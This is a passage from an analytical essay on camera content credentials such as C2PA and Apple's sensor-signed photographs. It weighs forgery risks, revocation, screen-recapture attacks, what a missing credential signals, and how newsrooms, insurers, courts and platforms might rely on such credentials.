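The credential has been forged twice and is still very informative, since it cuts the risk from one in ten to less than one in 200. (The numbers are invented. Nobody has published real ones.)

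Revoking the right device can reduce forgeries further. Biddle and colleagues cited measurements showing that a tiny fraction of the users of Gnutella, a file-sharing network, supplied most of its files, so those users were good targets for legal action. Forged photographs may also come mainly from a few compromised phones. If so, Apple could remove many forgeries at once by revoking one sensor. According to Apple's account, quoted in Schneier's *Apple's Verified Photography System* (2026), the revocation service keeps a private record of which sensor took each reference image, and viewers' devices check pictures against lists they already hold, so nobody learns which picture a person is looking at. C2PA had rejected lists because they would be too long to download from every issuer. Apple avoids this problem because it is the only issuer.

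Most photographers also want the system to stay secure, unlike the people who bought copy-protected films. Those customers gained something when DVD encryption failed, whereas an honest photographer whose camera proves unreliable loses the proof attached to years of work, and so has good reason to report a fault. Gregory recalls that WITNESS and its partners began building trusted capture tools about fifteen years ago, when people were dismissing real footage from places such as Syria as false. They lobbied phone makers, including Apple, to add a "proof mode" to every camera. Starling Lab worked with Canon and Reuters on the same problem for photojournalists. But support from most photographers doesn't prevent forgery, because a forger needs only one camera.

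Signing at the sensor is the strongest reason to expect a better record. It blocks two attacks that were possible on the Pixel and in remote face checks: inserting false data on the way from the sensor and compromising the operating system. According to PetaPixel's *Researchers Come Up With Foolproof Method to Certify Real Photos* (2026), a team at ETH Zurich took the same approach as Apple, proposing a chip that signs images, video and sound as it captures them, because C2PA's software could be hacked.

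Apple's version soon faced a partial test when a hacker team called Calif released a video of a jailbroken iPhone 18 Pro in November 2026. MacRumors' *iPhone Jailbreak Gets Past Lockdown Mode and Survives an Update* (2026) reports that the phone was in Lockdown Mode, an extra-secure setting, and that the jailbreak appeared to survive a system update. That degree of control was enough to forge a credential on a Pixel. Apple designed Reference Image to withstand it, and no forged reference image has come to light in the month since. This is consistent with Apple's claim but doesn't confirm it, because Calif demonstrated only a jailbreak, not an attempt to forge a photograph.

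Before Apple's launch, Buchanan suspected that the company's control of both hardware and software would give it a significant advantage, and that photographing a screen might then become the easiest attack. This was a real forecast, unlike the five in the table, and it fits the history of copy protection, where people could still film the television after the cable was encrypted. If Buchanan is right, sensor signing will make cameras much harder to attack from the inside and leave recapture as the easiest option.

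### The harm from one forgery

Even if forgeries are rare, a single one can harm someone who acts on it. The Lancaster bridge hoax did its damage within hours, while Nikon took weeks or longer to revoke its certificates. Revocation can stop people from relying on a forgery later, but it can't undo the passengers' delays. The harm may also continue after a forgery is exposed. flyingpenguin's *Cryptographic Provenance of C2PA Ain’t Gonna Stop Deepfakes* quotes Alex Bores, a New York politician, who concedes that for victims of deepfake pornography "even a clearly labeled fake can have real-world consequences".

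Forgers also choose their targets. The two signed fakes on the picture desk are unlikely to be a random sample of the hundred, because someone who takes the trouble to forge a credential probably has a purpose. The risk in a photograph that could stop a railway or move a share price may therefore be far above 0.4%.

A rough way to compare the two sides is:

total harm = number of fakes that people believe × average harm of each

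Suppose that without credentials people believe all 100 fakes, each of which does one unit of harm, and that with credentials they believe only the two signed ones. Total harm then falls unless a signed fake does at least fifty times as much harm as an ordinary one. That seems unlikely for most hoaxes, which a credential would make only somewhat more believable. It could happen with a picture that triggers an automatic response, or one that an editor publishes without a telephone call because the signature was valid. So whether credentials help overall depends partly on how much other checking people give up when they rely on them.

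Revocation also carries a risk that copy protection did not have. One of Schneier's readers asked what would prevent someone from compromising a journalist's phone to invalidate the evidence on it. Apple's power to revoke individual photographs could limit the damage, but only if Apple can tell which pictures came before the compromise. An attacker might find it easier to discredit a real photograph this way than to make a false one.

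### What liveness checks have that cameras lack

A face check compares the face at the sensor with an enrolled one. A camera has no enrolled subject, because a photograph can show anything, so the software cannot check for the particular shape of the Lancaster bridge.

A face check can also prompt the applicant to move. A stranger who sees a photograph online can't ask the photographer to do the same. A picture desk in touch with the photographer could ask for another shot from a different spot, which may be the closest photography comes to such a prompt.

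Cameras also don't limit attempts. A phone locks after a few wrong fingerprints, but a photographer can take any number of pictures of a screen and publish the best one. Scoop missed about 5% of recaptures on the iPhone. If each try were independent, thirteen tries would give about an even chance that at least one would get through. Repeated pictures of the same screen aren't independent, so the true number could be much higher. Even so, a published error rate for single pictures understates what a patient hoaxer can do.

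A camera can record evidence that a webcam selfie usually lacks, such as the depth map that Scoop uses. A signed timestamp lets people compare the picture with the weather, a river gauge or other photographs from the same hour. Several frames from slightly different positions would show near objects shifting relative to far ones, and video helped many liveness programs in NIST's tests. Few cameras yet collect all of this. Apple's account of its secure negative lists pixels, metadata and time limits, but no depth map.

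### Whether these systems "keep failing"

Buchanan concludes that C2PA on Android is broken in a way that nobody can realistically patch. This is fair if a credential is supposed to be an absolute guarantee. A valid credential from an Android phone does not rule out a generated image, just as encryption did not keep films off the internet and a passed face check does not rule out an impostor. Makers and headline writers encourage people to judge credentials by that standard when they use words like "foolproof". Apple promises a "guarantee", although it concedes in the same document that "no security system is perfect" and describes what it will do when a forgery gets through.

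The verdict is less fair if the aim is to make attacks harder. Even recapture takes more work than an ordinary digital fake, though Liu and colleagues don't consider the need for a television and a mounted phone a great obstacle. The difficulty can also drop sharply. When public software could take over an updated Pixel, forging its credentials required a suitable phone and some technical confidence, a small barrier compared with the profit from a successful fraud.

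The small number of known forgeries does not prove that camera credentials are hard to forge. Horshack and Buchanan were demonstrating faults, whereas criminals have made substantial sums by fooling face checks. One likely reason for the difference is that few people look at a photograph's credentials, so there is little to gain from forging them. If newsrooms and insurers start to rely on these credentials, forgers will have more to gain, and the small number of forgeries in the first few years will be a poor guide to later years.

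The difficulty of forging a photograph also changes from month to month, but a permanent "valid" result doesn't reflect this. A Pixel photograph from a week when public software could take over the phone deserves less weight than one from a week when no such software existed. To tell them apart, a viewer needs a date from outside the phone, because a forger would want to date the photograph to a week without such software.

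## Which attackers and uses camera credentials can cover

A camera credential's value depends on who might want to fake the picture and what the viewer can do to check it. A hoaxer has far fewer resources than an intelligence service. A picture desk can phone the photographer, while someone scrolling through a feed usually can't. The table lists seven threats to a photograph like the one of the flooded bridge.

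| Threat | What a credential promises | What it needs | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Editing after capture** | A changed picture no longer matches its signature | A validator, and a manifest that is still in the file | Someone can strip the manifest and post the edited copy without it |
| **A generated image with no credential** | Nothing | Viewers who have reason to expect a credential | Most genuine photographs have no credential either |
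| **A lone fraudster who photographs a screen** | Signed depth data, on cameras that record them | A good recapture test | Fakes that the test misses, especially after many tries |
| **A group with compromised devices** | Revocation, once someone finds the forgeries | Validators that check for revocation | Every forgery that people believe before then |
| **A state or an insider with signing access** | Very little | Controls inside the organisation that signs | Forgeries that pass every technical check |
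| **A staged or falsely captioned scene** | A date, and perhaps a place, to compare with the caption | A viewer who sees the signed data | Staging, and false captions that fit the date and place |
| **A genuine photo denounced as fake** | Evidence that a camera took the picture | A credential that dates from the capture and has survived | Genuine photos whose makers had no way to sign |

### Edits, and accurate records that mislead

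Credentials handle editing best, because each later manifest lists what an editor changed. But Epstein points out in *C2PA and media authentication* that if even one program that handles the picture doesn't support the standard, the chain breaks permanently.

An accurate record of edits can also discredit a genuine picture, without any forgery. Young and colleagues use the term "reversal" for attacks that make real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real. In one of their scenarios, someone uses a generative AI tool to make a trivial change to a genuine photograph, and the tool accurately records that AI altered part of it. A checker that reads only the tool's watermark then reports the whole photograph as AI-made or AI-modified, and anyone who wants to dismiss the photograph can cite that result.

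Young and colleagues recommend that validators show a thumbnail of the original and mark the region that changed. If AI removed a lamp post from one corner of the bridge picture, the viewer could see that the flood was in the original. This works only if social media platforms keep these details, or at least let people download them. It would also help photographers who cause the same confusion by accident, since some photo apps apply AI touch-ups without the user realising.

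The opposite attack gives an AI-generated image a credential that attributes it to a camera. In the version Young and colleagues describe, the attacker signs with a stolen certificate. A validator can catch this only after someone has reported the theft and the list of trusted signers reflects it.

Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of outcomes from a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint to determine which results are safe to show the public. Only 20 gave high confidence. In those, either the file has a valid manifest that matches it, or a watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file exactly. Young and colleagues would generally show the public only these results and give investigators access to the weaker ones. Their analysis covered media that a secure online service had made and signed, not photographs from a stranger's camera.

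### What a missing credential tells a viewer

Someone who posts a generated image doesn't have to forge a credential if nobody expects one. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) includes the case of a fabricated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon that circulated as breaking news in 2023. The arithmetic gives little support for treating the lack of a credential as a warning sign for such pictures.

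Let p be the share of genuine photographs that reach viewers with a credential, and q the share of forgeries that do. A missing credential then changes the odds of forgery as follows:

new odds = old odds × (1 − q) ÷ (1 − p)

The effect is largest when no forgery has a credential (q = 0). The table is for this case, with a viewer who initially thought the picture had an even chance of being forged.

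| Genuine photos with a credential | Odds of forgery multiply by at most | Chance of forgery rises from 50% to at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 50.5% |
| 50% | 2 | 67% |
| 90% | 10 | 91% |
| 98% | 50 | 98% |

If only 2% of genuine photographs reach the viewer with a credential, a missing credential is almost no evidence that a photograph is fake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that most upload routes remove credentials. Suppose 90% of genuine photographs start with a credential and one in ten of those credentials survives. Then only 9% of genuine photographs reach the viewer with one, and a missing credential multiplies the odds that a photograph is fake by at most 1.1.

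A missing credential is much more informative when the supposed source signs nearly everything. In April 2022 a fake video with the BBC's logo blamed Ukraine for a missile attack that had killed 57 people at a station in the Donbas. Laura Ellis, the BBC's head of technology forecasting, told IBC, a broadcasting trade organisation, that "the only thing we could do was tweet denials". If the BBC signed 98% of the videos on its own site, the last row of the table would apply to an unsigned video there, but not to a copy on social media, which could have lost its credential on the way.

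A public figure could benefit in the same way. If they consistently sign their own media, an unsigned fake becomes harder to pass off as theirs, as the US National Security Agency and its Australian, Canadian and British partners point out in *Strengthening Multimedia Integrity in the Generative AI Era* (2025).

### A fraudster with a screen and many tries

The viewer has to rely on a recapture test to catch a lone fraudster who photographs a screen. Suppose an organisation receives 1,000 contested images with valid signatures, and half of them are photographs of screens. If its test passes every genuine image and misses 5% of the forgeries, about the share that Scoop missed on an iPhone, then 500 genuine images and 25 forged ones pass. About 4.8% of the passing images are therefore forged.

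Now suppose each forger can take 20 photographs, test them in private and submit one that passes. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

About 321 of the 500 forgers now get through, so their pictures make up about 39% of the 821 that pass. The test is as accurate on each photograph as before, but the organisation never sees the forgeries that fail.

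Treating the tries as independent is a simplification, because 20 photographs of the same screen have a lot in common. In the extreme case, 5% of forgers have equipment that always passes the test and the other 95% have equipment that never does. Repeated tries then make no difference, and the forged share stays at 4.8%. But forgers can also learn from their failures, which could make 20 tries more effective than the formula assumes. The 39% therefore illustrates how much repeated tries can matter, and a real figure could be higher or lower.

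Limiting forgers to three independent tries would reduce the share who get through to about 14%. An organisation can enforce such a limit if it keeps the test on its own server and records every submission. A public validator that reports recapture test results to anyone who asks can't easily do so. Young and colleagues raise a similar concern about watermark detectors, which attackers could query repeatedly to learn what gets past them, and advise extra safeguards before making such detectors public.

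### Compromised devices, insiders and staged scenes

A group with several compromised phones doesn't have to photograph a screen, and it may be able to continue after one phone is revoked. Its pictures may also appear to come from several witnesses, as anonymous reference images can, so an editor should not treat each signature as a separate witness. Accounts from three people who can each describe what they saw are better evidence than three anonymous signed files.

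Young and colleagues expect the most advanced attackers, such as those working for states, to be able to undermine manifests, watermarks and fingerprints, even in their best current forms. If a state can obtain a valid credential for any fake it chooses, a credential on one of its pictures is no evidence that the picture is genuine. They also describe attackers overloading a validation service just before a disinformation campaign, so that nobody can check pictures when it matters. A rail operator that uses credentials would need another way to check pictures while the service is down, and the telephone calls it makes now would be enough.

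An insider at a camera maker, a certificate authority or a newsroom may be able to sign files without attacking the system, and those files can be technically perfect. The organisation itself has to prevent this, for example by requiring two people to approve the use of an important key and keeping a log that neither can alter. Outsiders rarely see whether such controls work.

Better security doesn't help with a staged scene, because the depth, time and place in the credential will be correct. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* cites a case study of Adobe's credentials in which the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, considered the credentials alongside source checks and editorial review. A signed date can still expose an old photograph reused with a false caption, which may be the more common problem because it takes less effort than staging a scene.

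### Proving that real footage is real

As fakes improve, people with something to hide can more easily dismiss genuine pictures as fake, a benefit researchers call the liar's dividend. The problem is older than today's image generators, as the dismissed footage from Syria shows. Young and colleagues point to a newer form, in which people use AI detector results to dismiss authentic content. They cite a January 2026 article in *The Atlantic* on how doubt became a weapon in Iran.

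The Norwegian photojournalist Nora Savosnick complained that she could not prove where her own picture came from. Arnesen (2025), in *Det er ikke mulig å bevise hvor bildet mitt kommer fra*, reports that Savosnick and the developer Corey Tegeler used their free time to build a C2PA tool for newsrooms and photographers.

The most developed wartime example is in Ukraine, where the public broadcaster, Suspilne, has begun to attach Content Credentials to photographs on its website. Readers can click a "cr" mark to see a picture's origin and edits. The charity BBC Media Action paid for two professional cameras that sign pictures and for services to transfer and process the files securely. The company SSL.com provided two kinds of certificate for free, one to protect the record of origin and edits and one to identify Suspilne as the publisher. Suspilne plans to extend the system to audio and video.

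Tim Murphy, an engineer who supported the project, became interested in the field while watching newsrooms manually check videos from Russia's invasion. A signature at capture can shorten that work for Suspilne's own pictures. If someone calls a picture fake, the broadcaster can show that a particular kind of camera signed it at a particular time and that its staff recorded the later edits. The accuser then has to allege something more specific that others can investigate, such as a compromised camera, a photographed screen or a staged scene.

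Kodera (2026) writes in the Japanese news site ITmedia that people first hoped C2PA would help them spot fakes, but that the practical task has turned out to be signing what is real. Kodera was reporting on a provenance conference in Tokyo on 13 October 2026, where Suspilne explained why it signs its journalism, according to IPTC.

The Ukrainian project is good evidence that a broadcaster at war considers signing worth the trouble and can fit it into its work. Suspilne's announcement includes no measurement of whether signing changes doubters' minds, so the project is not yet evidence that it does. Two cameras can cover only a small part of a war, and much of the disputed footage comes from witnesses with ordinary phones. Suspilne could sign a witness's video when publishing it, but the signature would show that the broadcaster vouches for the video, and viewers would still have to trust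 the broadcaster's checks.

### Newsrooms, insurers and courts

A newsroom that knows its photographers receives a far smaller share of forgeries than in the earlier example, where half the pictures were forged. A staff photographer who fakes a picture also risks their career. Suppose only 1% of the pictures the newsroom receives are forged, and it uses the same recapture test. With one try per forger, about 0.05% of the pictures that pass are forged. With 20 independent tries per forger, the share rises to about 0.6%.

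The picture desk has little doubt about its own staff, so the credential is probably more useful later, when strangers doubt the newspaper. To help then, it has to survive editing and distribution, and current projects concentrate on those stages. *Sony, Reuters partner on 'world-first' near-live workflow integrating C2PA metadata and TAMS* (Priestley, 2026) describes a system meant to keep the chain intact through editing, packaging and distribution. Agence France-Presse is working with the software company Dalet to add credentials to the encoding and delivery of news video, with a trial version due in early 2027, according to the trade site Media Innovation (2026). At the Tokyo conference, a Japanese broadcaster said it had already used C2PA in production for a year.

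The chain still has gaps. Kodera reports that Adobe Premiere supports C2PA but that other editing programs, particularly the specialised ones that broadcasters use for news, do not. Kodera advises broadcasters to check what their content systems preserve and to measure how many credentials survive the whole process. The measurement is especially useful because without it a newsroom can't tell its audience what a missing credential means. Readers also need to know that a publisher's signature belongs to the real publisher. IPTC keeps an Origin Verified News Publisher List for this purpose and presented it in Singapore in May 2026.

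Insurance is harder, because the person who takes the picture may profit from a fake. A credential could help an insurer reject a photograph of a dented car if the photograph was edited or taken before the policy began, but it can't show how the car was dented.

But an insurer can set conditions that a newspaper reader can't. It can ask claimants to take pictures during the claim, request an unexpected angle and count the attempts. For an expensive claim, it can send someone to look at the car. These measures address the repeated tries that made the share of forgeries so high in the earlier example. They also give an honest claimant whose phone doesn't sign pictures another way to support the claim.

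Courts can examine a photograph much more thoroughly. In US federal courts, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party offering a photograph to produce enough evidence to support a finding that the photograph is what the party claims. A witness who was at the scene can often provide this evidence. Under Rule 902(14), in force since 2017, a qualified person can certify that a digital copy matches its original, typically by comparing hashes, but this does not show that the original is what the party claims.

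Epstein, a former police detective who works for the forensics company Magnet, warns investigators that C2PA is a standard for recording provenance and does not tell them how to authenticate media. Epstein thinks examiners will more often have to explain to a court why a file has no manifest than interpret one. A missing manifest does not prove that a picture is authentic or that AI made it. Magnet sells software that reads credentials alongside more than 100 other data points, so the company gains if lawyers agree that credentials are not enough. The advice is still sound, because a court can usually question the photographer under oath and may be able to have an expert examine the phone, so it has little reason to decide the matter on a validator's result alone.

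### Public feeds and how people read labels

People scrolling through a feed have the fewest ways to check a picture, and they will see more credentials under California's AI Transparency Act. From January 2027, the law will require large online platforms to detect provenance data that follow a widely adopted standard. According to Young and colleagues, platforms must also keep the data where technically feasible, tell users when the data reliably indicate that a camera or an AI system made the content, and let users inspect the data.

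The researchers fear that the wording will also allow unsigned data, such as the editable date in an ordinary photograph. If a platform displays such data like a signed manifest, a date that a forger has changed will appear officially confirmed.

Research on AI labels suggests that even accurate labels can mislead. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews earlier work showing that warnings on disputed posts make people somewhat less likely to believe and share them. It reports that the tendency to trust unlabelled items more, which Lynch and Hanna also cited, persists even after researchers explain how the labelling works. In another experiment, Jakesch and colleagues showed people identical Airbnb host profiles, all written by humans. Describing a profile as AI-written reduced trust in it only when people thought they were looking at a mix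 of human and AI profiles.

People also read more into a label than it states. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes a study in which labels reduced trust in true headlines because participants assumed that AI had written the entire text. It also describes a comparison of ten label designs. All ten led people to believe that AI had generated or edited the content, but how much people trusted the label depended on its design. This tendency could make the reversal attack on a genuine photograph easier. If people take a label about partial AI use to mean that everything is artificial, a truthful note about an AI edit to a lamp post could make them doubt a photograph of a real flood.

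*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested a label on a probability sample of UK adults, which supports broader conclusions than the volunteer panels in many earlier studies. Half the participants saw a text labelled as AI-generated, and half saw the same text without the label. The label lowered the text's perceived accuracy but had limited other effects.

These experiments tested warnings and AI labels, often on text, so they are only indirect evidence of how people read a mark that vouches for a photograph. People trust posts without a warning more when other posts carry one. If they reason the same way about a mark that vouches for a photograph, they will trust unmarked photographs less. Young and colleagues expect this scepticism to grow as credentials become common.

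People might also read more into a positive mark than it supports. A Suspilne developer said that users "should not have to understand cryptography" to know whether they can trust an image. That is a reasonable aim for a broadcaster whose editors have checked the picture, but on an open platform without that check, a similar mark may mean only that a camera signed the file. Suspilne is still testing whether its users understand the information it displays, according to CEETV's *Providing Ukrainian audiences with content they can trust* (2026). Platforms would benefit from running similar tests before they have to choose a design to meet January's deadline.

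### Photographers who cannot or dare not sign

Even Suspilne, a national broadcaster, relied on a grant for its two signing cameras. A freelancer or a small local outlet may have no such help. A 2025 session at the UN's Internet Governance Forum, *Inclusion of the Global Majority in C2PA Technology*, discussed this problem, and its speakers included Suspilne's head and the editor of The Chanzo, a Tanzanian news outlet. People with a suitable phone may still not have signing switched on when something happens, and Epstein notes that changing the setting is not easy in an emergency.

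Others could sign but have good reason not to. The privacy protections in Apple's system and the Pixel reduce the risk of being identified but don't remove it. A credential that gives a phone model and a narrow time of capture could still help the police work out who in a small crowd took a picture, so a photographer may prefer to publish it with no data at all.

The NSA and its partners say that missing provenance information should not automatically make media less trustworthy, since privacy and technical limitations can be legitimate reasons for its absence. They also warn that once credentials are widespread, the public may suspect media that lack them for no obvious reason. The earlier table shows why this suspicion would be partly rational. If 90% of genuine photographs reached viewers with a credential, a missing credential could multiply the odds of forgery by ten.

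That multiplier would be wrong for photographers in a place where few people can sign their pictures. Suppose 90% of genuine photographs worldwide have a credential, but only 2% of those from a besieged city do. An editor in London receives an unsigned picture from the city and initially thinks there is a 10% chance that it is forged. Using the worldwide figure raises that estimate to as much as 53%, and the editor may well reject the picture, whereas using the city's figure raises it to 10.2% at most.

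Young and colleagues accept that contextual or forensic evidence may have to replace the credential when witnesses record atrocities without provenance tools. An editor checking the picture from the besieged city could compare the buildings with satellite images, look for other footage of the same street and try to reach someone who lives there.
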